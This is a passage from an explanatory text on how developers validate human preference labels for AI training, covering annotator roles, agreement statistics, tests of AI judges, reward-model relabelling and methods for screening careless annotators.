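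OpenAI gave more detail about the participants in a public survey, *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four answers to every prompt, and explained their choices. Participants had to be able to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

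In Coyne's terms, these participants gave evidence about opinion. They had no authority, because OpenAI reviewed the proposals from the survey and adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside. The company was open about this and about the bias that the English requirement introduced. It didn't claim that the public had decided how ChatGPT should behave.

### Written standards

A written standard seems to make validation possible, because anyone can compare a label with a text. OpenAI wants its rules to be specific enough that one person can write an answer and another can recognise it as clearly following or breaking them, and in some cases they are. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user wants help with a business plan for a tobacco company. A straightforward plan complies, while a reply that first raises the ethics of selling tobacco is a violation. An annotator who sincerely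 prefers the second reply has therefore given a wrong label by OpenAI's standard, and outsiders can see why and object to the standard.

The senator joke is harder. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) announced a version organised around five values, partly to help models use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, which favours writing the joke the user asked for. But minimising harm includes accounting for foreseeable consequences, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, presumably including the senator. Honesty might count against hinting at a bribe, although most readers don't take a joke as a statement of fact.

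In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the five values often conflict. He also objects that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so fail to teach what to do in difficult cases. An annotator can't learn which value should take priority from an example in which every value favours the same answer. The Model Spec does settle some conflicts. For instance, a user's request to be roasted generally outweighs the default rule against abuse. But the senator, unlike that user, hasn't agreed to be insulted.

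OpenAI acknowledges that its Model Spec leaves room for interpretation. It compares the document to a constitution, which needs case law to deal with situations its drafters didn't foresee. It revises the document partly because reasonable interpretations sometimes lead to different behaviour. In the 2025 survey it called the Model Spec "inherently underspecified". Its researchers could learn the "gold-standard intended interpretation" during internal review, but internal review was impractical for the hundreds of thousands of rankings they needed.

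They used the AI model for those rankings instead. OpenAI noted that this model had been trained with data related to human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the Model Spec. Some of the 80% agreement may therefore come from preferences the model had learned from people, and not from the text of the Model Spec.

A written standard settles the clear cases and turns the rest into disputes about what the text means. That is still an improvement if the labels are meant to record the designers' judgement, because people at OpenAI can say what OpenAI meant. A written standard helps much less if the labels are meant to record public opinion or actual harm, since the drafters could agree completely on what they meant and still be wrong about what the public thinks or what causes harm.

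A revision can also change which labels are correct. The October version dropped much of the detailed style guidance, so marking an answer down for breaking one of those rules would have been right before the revision but might be wrong after it. A developer that reuses old labels therefore needs to know which version the annotators were following.

Giving reasons can help with cases that the rules don't cover. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), for example, explains the company's intentions at length and warns that the model's outputs may not always match them. But two annotators can understand the same reasons and still weigh them differently. Developers also have little independent guidance on how to write model specs, according to Kembery, Lambert and colleagues' *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (2026).

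### Mixing the roles

Coyne argues that some roles can't be coherently combined. Authority and extension are "flatly inconsistent", because a panel can't speak for the public if the designers choose its members for agreeing with them. Suppose 40% of the public finds jokes like the one about the senator harmful and the designers don't. A screening test built from such jokes would remove that 40%, and the remaining panel would unanimously support the designers. The company could then present its own policy as the public's decision. Coyne warns that mixing roles this way can make responsibility appear to pass to the annotators while the designers keep control.

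The argument is convincing when both roles apply to the same question, but different people can fill them at different stages. In Collective Constitutional AI, a representative group has the authority to choose the principles, and an AI model extends the group's judgement to new cases by applying them. A developer could similarly ask a representative panel whether the model should joke about serving politicians, then test annotators on how well they apply the panel's answer.

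Coyne thinks extension and evidence usually mix poorly too, because labels can't follow two standards that differ. *BeaverTails* (2023), which collected safety labels from 70 full-time crowd workers, shows how one standard can displace another. The workers and researchers disagreed about how an assistant should handle topics such as gun control and marijuana legalisation. A quality-control team checked labels against the researchers' standards, and a batch needed 90% agreement to pass. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%.

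The researchers blamed the early disagreements on overly simple criteria, so clearer definitions may explain part of the rise. Either way, the workers learned to apply the researchers' standard. Extension requires this, but it makes the later labels poor evidence of what the workers would have said about gun control on their own.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) used the same 90% threshold but warned that aiming for complete agreement could introduce the research team's biases. This would be an odd worry if the labels were meant to record only the team's judgement, since the team's leanings are part of that judgement. The researchers apparently wanted the labels to reflect something beyond their own views, yet they accepted or rejected each batch by comparing it with those views.

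Coyne allows an exception when the designers want annotators to track the facts or the community's opinion. Almost any developer could claim this exception, so the useful test is how the developer responds when an annotator disagrees with a reference answer. A developer that wants to know whether the joke does harm should investigate the disagreement and sometimes change the reference answer. If it always corrects the annotator, it is using extension, even if it describes its method differently in its documentation.

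Evidence and authority are easier to combine. Coyne borrows a comparison with juries, whose verdicts people have reason to accept both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are chosen at random.

Incoherence also matters only where the targets differ. If the designers and the public would give the same label to nine jokes out of ten, confusing their views can affect only the tenth. A badly defined role may therefore leave most labels unchanged. The exceptions are likely to be contested items such as political jokes, judging by where the gaps appeared in OpenAI's survey.

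Coyne proposes splitting the task into parts. The company could choose the joke's tone, a survey could measure how many people find it offensive, and a representative panel could decide whether the model should tell it. Someone would then have to combine the results into one training signal, and Coyne accepts that choosing the weights raises the same question about roles. But annotators already combine these judgements when they give an ordinary preference label, using their own weights and leaving no record of them.

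### How much of the premise survives

Whether annotators set the standard depends on what their labels are meant to record. If the labels are meant to record a fact, such as whether readers come to believe that the senator takes bribes, annotators don't set the standard. If the labels are meant to record the designers' view or the community's, human judgement still defines the criterion, but it is not the judgement of the annotator whose work needs checking. A developer can ask the designers or survey the community, and can find that a careful, honest annotator got the answer wrong. The premise that annotators set the standard is close to true only when they serve as an authority. There is then no outside answer to compare with the panel's decision, so the developer can check only the procedure.

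This makes validation possible, but only relative to the chosen target. If the designers would allow the senator joke, a label that allows it is correct as a record of their view, even if the joke does harm. Coyne bases the choice of target partly on the kind of question the annotator must answer and partly on moral grounds, such as who should be responsible for the model and whether the public deserves a say. The choice can still be unclear. Coyne would settle offensiveness by consulting community opinion and political controversy by giving representatives authority, but the senator joke raises both issues.

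## What agreement between annotators or with an AI judge shows

Whatever a developer wants preference labels to record, agreement between annotators is the easiest thing to measure, because it takes only a second label for each item and no answer key. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual argument for relying on it, which is that if annotators who work independently agree more often than they would by chance, they must be responding to something they share. That is right, but what they share could be a view of which answer is better, a liking for long answers, or a misreading of the instructions.

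### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It can be high by chance when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose nine in ten of a chatbot's answers are harmless, and two annotators who know this each mark 90% of answers "harmless" at random, without reading any. They will agree on about 82% of items (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

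Cohen's kappa is the standard correction:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at random while keeping their own overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For the two annotators who never read anything, *p*ₒ and *p*ₑ are both 0.82, so kappa is 0. Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha apply the same idea to more than two annotators, and alpha can also be used with missing labels and graded scales.

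When two answers appear in random order, chance agreement on which is better is about 50%. At that rate, the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's annotators would mean a kappa of about 0.45.

Kappa corrects only for chance agreement. If two annotators always pick the longer answer, they agree on every item. Each picks the left-hand answer about half the time, so chance agreement is about 50% and their kappa is 1. They get a perfect score without judging quality, and a scheme that paid for agreement would pay them in full. If a researcher recorded their choices as "longer" and "shorter" instead of "left" and "right", chance agreement would also be 100%, and kappa would be zero divided by zero. A researcher would therefore notice the problem from kappa only if they already suspected length and coded the data for it.

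Careful people can also agree barely more often than they would by chance. When a population splits 60/40, as with the senator joke, two people from it will agree only 52% of the time, while two people clicking at random will agree 50% of the time. If the answers in each pair are shown in random order, those rates give kappas of 0.04 and 0. A developer would need about 2,400 items with two labels each just to get the margin of error on the agreement rate down to two percentage points, the size of that difference.

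Most real agreement figures lie between these extremes and fit several explanations. A developer would see 72.6% agreement if every pair had a clear answer but each annotator judged only 67% of pairs carefully and clicked at random on the rest. The figure would be the same if annotators were always careful but came from a population that split 84/16 on every pair, or if all annotators agreed on 45% of pairs and split evenly on the others.

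Collecting ten or twenty labels per pair would expose that last pattern, because some pairs would be unanimous and others evenly divided. But the extra labels would not distinguish the careless annotators from the divided population. An annotator who is careful 67% of the time and guesses otherwise picks the clear answer 84% of the time, so we would expect an 84/16 split on every pair under either explanation. Closer supervision would help only if carelessness were the cause.

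### Estimating error rates without an answer key

When three or more annotators label the same items, a researcher can use their agreement rates to estimate how often each of them is wrong. Dawid and Skene published the method in 1979. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they wanted to recover patients' true responses from recorded answers.

A simplified version shows how this is possible. Suppose every item has one right answer, the two options are right equally often, and annotators make their mistakes independently. If annotator *i* is right with probability *p*ᵢ, then two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong. Their agreement rate, *a*ᵢⱼ, is therefore

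$$a_{ij} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j), \quad\text{so}\quad 2a_{ij} - 1 = (2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1)$$

Say Ana and Ben agree on 74% of items, Ana and Cho on 58%, and Ben and Cho on 56%. The left-hand side of the second equation is then 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12 for the three pairs. Multiplying the two values that involve Ana and dividing by the one that doesn't gives 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, which is the square of 2*p* − 1 for Ana. The square root is 0.8, so Ana is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for Ben and 60% for Cho.

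The full method allows more than two labels and different rates for different kinds of mistake. Each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person gives each label when a particular label is the true one. An algorithm called expectation–maximisation, or EM, fills in the tables by alternating between two steps, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) writes out:

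1. Use the current confusion matrices to estimate how probable each true label is for each item.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct, and recalculate the confusion matrices and how common each label is.

The steps repeat until the numbers settle. For the first of them, the probability that item *i* has true label *k* is proportional to

$$\pi_k \prod_m C^{(m)}_{k,\,\ell_{im}}$$

where π*ₖ* is how common label *k* is, and *C* is the chance that annotator *m* would give the label they actually gave if *k* were true. Suppose Ana chooses poem A, while Ben and Cho choose poem B. The weight for A is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.072 and the weight for B is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.048. Poem A is right with probability 60%, even though it lost the vote. This makes the method better than majority voting when annotators really do differ in their errors.

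It depends on strong assumptions, however. Each item must have one true label, and annotators' judgments must be independent once that label is fixed. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) identifies this independence as the key assumption. According to *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021), it requires that annotators' behavior stays constant and that an item affects their judgments only through its true label. The length of a response, for example, must not influence them.

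If it does, the estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose Ana reads everything and is always right, while Ben and Cho always pick the longer answer, which is better 60% of the time. Ben and Cho agree with each other on every item, and Ana agrees with each of them on 60%. From these rates, the formula above gives Ben and Cho an accuracy of 100% and Ana an accuracy of 60%. Anyone who weighted labels by these estimates would ignore Ana's, although she was the only one who read the answers.

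A model that assumes one true label can record differences in taste as errors, even when every annotator is careful. If three of five annotators always prefer rhymed poems and the other two always prefer jokes, the model can fit the data perfectly by treating the rhymed poem as correct and the other two annotators as wrong every time. GLAD, an extension of the method, adds a term for how easy each item is. It sets the probability of a correct label at 1/(1 + e^−αβ), where α is the annotator's ability and β is the item's easiness. When β is 0, every annotator has a 50% chance of being correct, so GLAD can fit a pair that splits annotators evenly. But it represents the pair as a very hard question with a hidden answer, and a choice between two poems about a goldfish may have no correct answer.

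Agreement rates alone also can't show whether annotators are mostly right or mostly wrong. The calculation for Ana gave the square of 2*p* − 1, and −0.8 has the same square as 0.8, so accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% would produce the same agreement rates as 90%, 80% and 60%. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same ambiguity between a rational person and an anti-rational one, and researchers deal with it in the same way, by adding an assumption. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), which used the method to combine the labels of two AI classifiers, built in an expectation that each was more often right than wrong. It also started the estimation from 400 human labels that it treated as correct, so those labels became a reference that nobody checks. With only two annotators, some such starting point is needed, because two separate error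 rates can't be worked out from a single agreement rate.

The method can't be used on most preference data, because developers often buy only one label per pair. Where it can be used, the researcher has to trust that EM has found a good solution, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* notes is hard to establish in general.

### Items with several reasonable ratings

Developers also assume that each item has one true label when they test AI judges, the language models that rate other models' answers. They collect several human ratings per item, reduce them to one gold label, usually by majority vote, and count how often the judge matches it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that this can lead developers to choose the wrong judge, because rating forms often make people choose one option when they consider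 several reasonable.

They compare forced choice, where the rater picks one option, with response sets, where the rater selects all the options that could reasonably apply.

Suppose 100 people have to say whether the joke about the senator is toxic, and 40 say yes and 60 say no. The 60 may all think "yes" would be unreasonable, or they may think both answers are defensible and have said no only because they had to pick one. If the form had let people select every answer they found reasonable, 40 would have ticked "yes" in the first case and all 100 in the second. A filter that blocks anything at least half of raters think could reasonably be called toxic would therefore allow the joke in the first case and block it in the second, even though the forced-choice data are the same in both.

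An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), proves that researchers can't recover response sets from such data, even if raters make no mistakes, unless the form has a separate option for every combination of answers a rater might want to give. For a yes-or-no question, it can be enough to add "maybe" and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

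How the question is asked affects the choice of judge because people and AI models may choose differently when more than one answer is reasonable. If people tend to choose "not toxic" when in doubt and a model tends to choose "toxic", the two will often disagree even though they would rate the same answers as reasonable. Another model that shares the human tendency might look like a better judge despite being worse at identifying which answers are reasonable.

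The earlier version tested five commercial models on Civil Comments, a public set of online comments rated for toxicity. Each rater had to pick a single answer, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often someone who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". Whatever they assumed, Claude Sonnet 3.5 did best on the usual measure, agreement with the majority label. The table shows, for two of the models, the share of comments on which the model would have made the same allow-or-block decision as the human raters.

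| Assumed chance of also accepting "toxic" | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

If the chance was zero, the usual measure picked the right judge by a wide margin, but at 30% it picked one that did about a third worse than the best available. The study makes a strong case that forced-choice ratings can't settle which judge is better. It gives weaker evidence about how often developers choose badly in practice, because that depends on a quantity nobody measured for these comments.

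In the final version, which covers 11 rating tasks and 9 models, the worst result of standard validation was 31% below the best alternative, compared with 34% in the earlier version.

Simulations in the earlier version also suggest how to spend an annotation budget. On 30% of items, an allow-or-block decision based on one person's rating differed from the decision the whole population would have made. Collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than any other change the researchers tried. But a form with enough options did as well with one rating per item as a forced choice did with three. Raters' careless mistakes affected comparisons between judges less than expected, because they lowered every judge's score similarly. They had a much larger effect on estimates of how much toxic content there was.

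Preference labels have the same problem. An annotator who would be happy with either goldfish poem still has to choose one, and another annotator who feels the same may choose the other. Their disagreement does not show that they were careless or have different tastes, and an option for "either could reasonably be called better" would remove it.

### Reward models as checkers of people

AI models can relabel a whole dataset cheaply, so researchers have also used them to check human labels. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) used eight reward models that had done well on a public benchmark to score the answers in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which crowd workers had labelled. For each pair of answers, they counted how many of the models gave the higher score to the answer the worker had chosen.

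| Reward models agreeing with the worker | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

More than a quarter of the labels therefore had little or no support from the committee. Some of these look like plain mistakes. When one user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, one answer suggested a bed and toys, and another advised asking the dog. The worker preferred the second, though they may have been rewarding it as a joke.

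Yeh and colleagues call the eight models "gold" and treat disagreement with them as a sign of unreliable labels. The strength of that sign depends on whether the models make mistakes independently. If they did, and each was right 70% of the time, all eight would be wrong on about one pair in 15,000, so a label they all disagreed with would almost certainly be bad. But if the models learned from similar data, all eight could make the same mistake.

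Such models often share training data. Yeh and colleagues note that developers typically train them on collections such as UltraFeedback. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) built that collection, described in *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, by having GPT-4 score about 256,000 answers. If GPT-4 tends to give higher scores to answers of a certain length or tone, every model trained on the collection can learn the same tendency.

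Some reward models have also been trained on the human labels they might be used to check. Cui and colleagues trained UltraRM on GPT-4's scores and several human datasets, including Anthropic's helpfulness data. It chose the same answer as Anthropic's workers 71.0% of the time, compared with 66.7% for a version trained on GPT-4's scores alone. This overlap makes human labels look better than they otherwise would, because a model tends to agree with the labels it was trained on. A committee that included such models would therefore, if anything, find too few disagreements.

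Cui and colleagues present the 71.0% as the model's accuracy, so they count the other 29% as the model's errors. Yeh and colleagues would count the same kind of disagreement against the workers. The disagreement alone doesn't show which reading is right.

Yeh and colleagues then gathered better evidence by having three people relabel 160 pairs, 40 from each row of the table. The new annotators could also answer that both responses were good or both bad, and they explained their choices. They agreed with a worker's label more often when more reward models had matched it, so the committee's votes do track something that people recognise.

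When all eight models and most of the new annotators opposed the original label, the researchers attributed 64% of cases to mislabelling. That figure comes from at most 40 pairs and leaves out pairs where the new annotators sided with the worker against the models, so it isn't the error rate for the whole row. When the three new annotators disagreed among themselves, the researchers attributed only 2% of cases to mislabelling. Most of the rest came from different thresholds for a good answer, different criteria, or questions of taste, such as where to go on holiday. Unanimous opposition from a committee of models therefore seems useful for finding labels to recheck, but disagreement between people is a poor guide to mistakes.

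The new annotators also thought both answers were bad in many of the harmlessness pairs. The reward models' output could not show this. Part of the low agreement on harmlessness may therefore come from requiring a preferred answer in pairs where there was none.

Yeh and colleagues then cleaned the dataset automatically and trained a model on the result. Its answers won or tied against those of a model trained on the original data in up to 77% of comparisons. However, GPT-4 judged the comparisons, and such reward models had also learned much of what they knew from GPT-4's scores. Some of the improvement may therefore be a shift towards answers that GPT-4 scores highly.

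### Replacing one annotator with an AI judge

A developer who wants to replace an annotator with an AI judge needs to know whether the judge's labels are at least as good as a person's. The judge's labels may not even be stable. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) studied how AI judges contradict their own ratings across several text-generation tasks. AltRA-Test, which Omar and colleagues released in November 2026, compares a judge with people by measuring how agreement changes when the judge joins a human panel.

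For each item, the test draws three human labels at random and calculates Krippendorff's alpha across all the items. It then replaces one of the three labels with the AI judge's and calculates alpha again. It repeats this many times on random resamples of the items, to see how much the difference could be due to luck. The judge passes if the researchers can be confident, at the 5% significance level, that agreement hasn't fallen by more than a set margin:

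$$\varepsilon = 0.1 \times (1 - \alpha_{\text{human}})$$

If human alpha is 0.60, the margin is 0.04, so the mixed panel's alpha must be reliably above 0.56. If human alpha is 0.90, the margin falls to 0.01 and the threshold rises to 0.89. The test doesn't require the same people to label every item, so it suits preference data, where many annotators may each judge only a few items. About 100 items are often enough.

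Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each combination. The dataset mattered more than the model. Every model passed on one set of restaurant-style opinion ratings, and none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where human alpha was 0.90 and no mixed panel had an alpha above 0.61.

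Passing shows that the judge agrees with the annotators, which doesn't prove it is right, so the researchers looked for a dataset where they could check both. CIFAR-10H contains human labels for small photographs whose true categories are known, and the average annotator got 94% of them right. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. In simulations with 200 items, judges better than the simulated humans passed 98% of the time, and worse ones less than 5%.

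These are very good results for a test that doesn't use the correct answers. But each photograph has one right category, and the people labelling them agreed closely (alpha of 0.88). In most of the datasets where people chose between AI outputs, alpha was below 0.2. It was 0.12 for one set of generated images and 0.01 for one set of synthetic speech.

When people agree that little, a judge that answers at random can pass the test. If human alpha is 0.05 and a random label replaces one of the three human labels, only one of the three pairs of labels still agrees more often than chance, so alpha falls to about 0.017. That drop of 0.033 is within the test's margin of 0.095. In the simulations, a random judge never passed when human alpha was above 0.1 but began to pass below it. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2, which rules out many preference datasets.

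A judge can also pass a test of agreement by ignoring minority preferences. Suppose that in every pair of answers, 80% of people prefer the same one, and the judge always picks it. Two randomly chosen people will agree 68% of the time, but the judge will agree with a randomly chosen person 80% of the time, so adding it raises agreement. This is an improvement if annotators are all trying to identify the same correct answer and the other 20% are making mistakes, but a serious loss if the labels are evidence of what a community thinks.

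Omar and colleagues found an example in DICES-350, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations. Four models passed the test when it used all the annotators together. When the researchers ran it separately for 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only one model passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators. The researchers also offer a stricter version of the test, in which a judge fails if it makes the panel agree too much.

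Neither version can detect errors that the judge shares with the annotators. A judge that favors longer answers will agree with annotators who do the same. A more accurate judge may even do worse. If most annotators believe an answer that cites an invented medical study and the judge rejects it, adding the judge to the panel lowers agreement, and enough items like that will make the judge fail.

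## Screening annotators for careless work

Agreement rates alone can't distinguish a careless annotator from a careful one with unusual tastes, so developers also examine annotators individually. Screening uses each person's work to estimate how careful they were. Annotators may work harder because they know someone is checking, but that is a question of incentives rather than screening.

Developers combine several signs of carelessness. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which collected human judgements of how AI agents handle private information, required a written reason with every item. A language model scored how specific the reasons were and flagged weak ones. The researchers then reviewed annotators with many flags and, where they confirmed a problem, deleted all of that person's labels. They also tracked the time people took and removed clearly rushed work. These signs can expose a bad annotator,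 but a developer can't use them to estimate what share of the items the annotator considered properly without a model of what careless work looks like.

In the model that Liu and colleagues use, an annotator treats each item with care with probability η, the commitment level, and tosses a coin for the rest. On a careful item, the annotator picks the first answer with probability *p*, the share of the population who prefer it. The overall chance of picking the first answer is therefore

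$$P(Z=1) = \eta p + \frac{1-\eta}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

If 70% of people prefer poem A, an annotator who is always careful picks it 70% of the time, one who is careful on half the items and picks at random on the rest chooses it 60% of the time, and one who always picks at random chooses it 50% of the time. The model uses the same η for every item, although people probably skim two long answers more often than two short poems.

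### Checking against an expert

Suppose an expert labels the same item and picks the first answer with probability *p*ₑ. When the annotator tosses a coin, the two match half the time. When the annotator is careful, they match if both pick the first answer or both pick the second, which has probability *p p*ₑ + (1 − *p*)(1 − *p*ₑ). Putting the two cases together gives

$$P(\text{match}) = \frac{1 + c\,\eta}{2}, \qquad c = 4\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

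The number *c* measures how much a careful annotator and the expert agree. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. If each of them prefers the same answer with probability 0.6, *c* is only 0.04, and a fully careful annotator matches the expert 52% of the time.

The table shows roughly how many checks a developer would need to keep the risk of each mistake (passing the careless annotator or failing the careful one) at about 5%, if every pair were equally close.

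| Chance that each prefers the same answer | *c* | Match rate of a fully careful annotator | Checks to tell them from a coin tosser | Checks to tell them from someone careful on 80% of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 | 52% | 6,800 | 169,000 |
| 70% | 0.16 | 58% | 420 | 10,300 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 82% | 20 | 440 |

The last column is closer to what a company wants to know, since few annotators answer every item at random. Liu and colleagues give the example of a company that expects annotators to take care on 95% of items and penalises anyone who does so on fewer than 80%.

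More checks are needed when the expert's choices vary. If the expert always picked whichever answer most people prefer, *c* in the 70% row would rise to 0.4, and about 1,500 checks would be enough instead of 10,300. The 100 to 500 inspected labels that Liu and colleagues calculated for three real datasets were a best case, so a company using ordinary experts should expect to need more.

The preference probabilities in that calculation came from a reward model for PKU-SafeRLHF (a safety dataset), from people's ratings for HelpSteer, and from GPT-4's scores for UltraFeedback. The UltraFeedback result therefore depends on how close GPT-4's scores for the answers were, and people might have found the same pairs easier or harder to judge.

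Even with unlimited checks, a company can learn only the product of *c* and η from the match rate. A rate of 58% fits a fully careful annotator if *c* is 0.16, but it also fits someone who is careful on half the items if *c* is 0.32. Liu and colleagues' test assumes that the company knows *c*. The company could estimate *c* from annotators it knows to be careful, but it would need some way other than this test to identify them.

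The value of *c* can also be negative. Suppose an annotator has a 90% chance of preferring the funnier of two poems and the expert has only a 10% chance. Then *c* is −0.64. The annotator will match the expert 18% of the time by reading carefully and 50% of the time by tossing a coin, so the company would dismiss this annotator for reading carefully.

### Asking the same question twice

Liu and colleagues suggest using annotators as their own experts. In a self-consistency check, the developer shows an annotator some items twice and counts how often the two labels agree. For a coin tosser they agree half the time. For a careful annotator they agree with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ allows for honest inconsistency. It is 0 for someone who always makes the same choice again and 1 for someone whose second choice is no better than a guess. The agreement rate is then

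$$P(\text{same label twice}) = \eta\left(1 - \frac{\delta}{2}\right) + \frac{1-\eta}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

This is the formula for the expert check with 1 − δ in place of *c*. Repeating an item is therefore more informative than showing it to an expert when 1 − δ is larger than *c*, that is, when careful annotators agree with themselves more reliably than with the expert. If δ is 0.02, a fully careful annotator gives the same label 99% of the time, and someone careful on 80% of items does so 89% of the time. Fewer than 60 repeated items are enough to tell them apart, whether or not the expert shares their taste in poems.

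Liu and colleagues compared the two methods by simulating the repeat test 10,000 times for each setting. The test beat their best-case figure for experts over a wide range of sample sizes, especially on PKU-SafeRLHF, where most pairs were close. But the simulated annotators followed the formula exactly, and the researchers chose the values of δ. The result supports repeat checks if careful people are consistent, which the researchers consider a natural assumption but didn't test.

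The ten people who repeated their judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were much less consistent than that. Their 68.0% repeat rate implies that δ was 0.64 if they were always careful, or that they were careful on only 37% of items if δ was 0.02. They repeated 73.9% of their strong preferences and 58.6% of their slight ones, so a single δ for all items also looks too simple. The option of answering "about the same" probably lowered these rates somewhat.

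If δ were 0.64, the developer would need about 1,900 repeated items, instead of fewer than 60, to tell a fully careful annotator from one who is careful on 80% of items. Repeat checks would still work better than checks against an expert on close pairs, but expert checks would work better on pairs where the annotator and the expert each had more than an 80% chance of preferring the same answer.

How well the repeat test works depends on whether a 70/30 split over the goldfish poems comes from a divided population or from inconsistent individuals. It works very well in a divided population, where every careful annotator is perfectly consistent. If individuals are inconsistent, a careful annotator gives the same label twice only 58% of the time. They would match an expert of the same kind equally often, so the repeat test has no advantage over comparing their labels with an expert's.

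The formula also assumes that an annotator who was careful the first time will be careful the second time. If annotators instead decide each time whether to be careful, someone who is careful on 80% of items is careful on both occasions only 64% of the time. Even if their careful answers never changed, their labels would agree 82% of the time rather than the 90% the formula predicts, so the developer would underestimate how often they are careful. Memory causes the opposite error, because someone who remembers a random click can repeat it. A longer gap between the two showings reduces that risk but gives honest annotators more time to change their minds.

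Fixed habits are a more serious problem. An annotator who always clicks the left-hand answer will get a perfect score if the developer shows the pair in the same order both times. Swapping the order catches this, because the annotator will then contradict themselves every time. It doesn't catch an annotator who always picks the longer answer, since that person can choose at a glance, without reading either answer, and still appear fully careful.

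### Gold questions

A gold question is an item with an answer agreed in advance, which the developer mixes into the ordinary work. If the answer is certain enough, every careful annotator will choose it, so *c* is 1 and an annotator gets each gold question right with probability (1 + η)/2. Someone who answers by tossing a coin has a 3% chance of getting five right in a row. Someone careful on 80% of items gets 90% right and has less than a 5% chance of getting 29 right in a row.

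Twenty-nine gold questions can therefore make a distinction that took about 440 expert checks even in the easiest row of the table above. The number of gold questions needed depends on how certain their answers are. If careful people would reject just one answer in twenty, it rises from 29 to about 110.

In a separate paper on such questions, Liu and colleagues give two rules for choosing them, which are that the answer should be certain and the item should look like ordinary work. A request for the history of the bed, with two similar overviews to choose from, has no certain answer. A line such as "Please select the first option" does have one, but an annotator who is skimming can recognise it as a test and pay attention only to that item.

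One proposal is to use a reward model to find suitable gold questions. The developer scores every pair and keeps those whose predicted preference is furthest from 50%. On most of six preference datasets, among the 10% of pairs the model was most certain about, its choice matched the existing label more than 90% of the time. Experts can then remove any doubtful items, which seems wise, because a reward model can be confident for a bad reason. If it favours long answers, its gold questions will tend to have long correct answers, and an annotator who always picks the longer answer will pass. A developer could guard against this by including gold questions whose correct answer is the shorter one.

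To test the rules, the researchers recruited 90 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. Each person saw nine prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and chose the safer of two answers to each. Two of the nine were gold questions. Half the participants saw these two in the same format as the other items, and the other half saw them with an added line telling them which answer to select. The researchers then compared accuracy on the other seven items between people who got both gold questions right and those who missed at least one.

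| Type of gold question | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary appearance | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that ordinary-looking gold questions are better at identifying good annotators, but their results support this only weakly. With seven items per person, a gap of 11.1 points is less than one extra correct answer each. The advantage over instructed questions is 4.1 points, which chance could easily produce in samples this small. Two gold questions are also very few, since someone tossing a coin would pass both a quarter of the time.

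The instructed questions may also have measured something other than care. One added instruction was to select a reply explaining how to use social media to make an ex-partner feel bad, though the main task was to choose the safer reply. An annotator who read both replies closely and chose the safer one would have failed the question.

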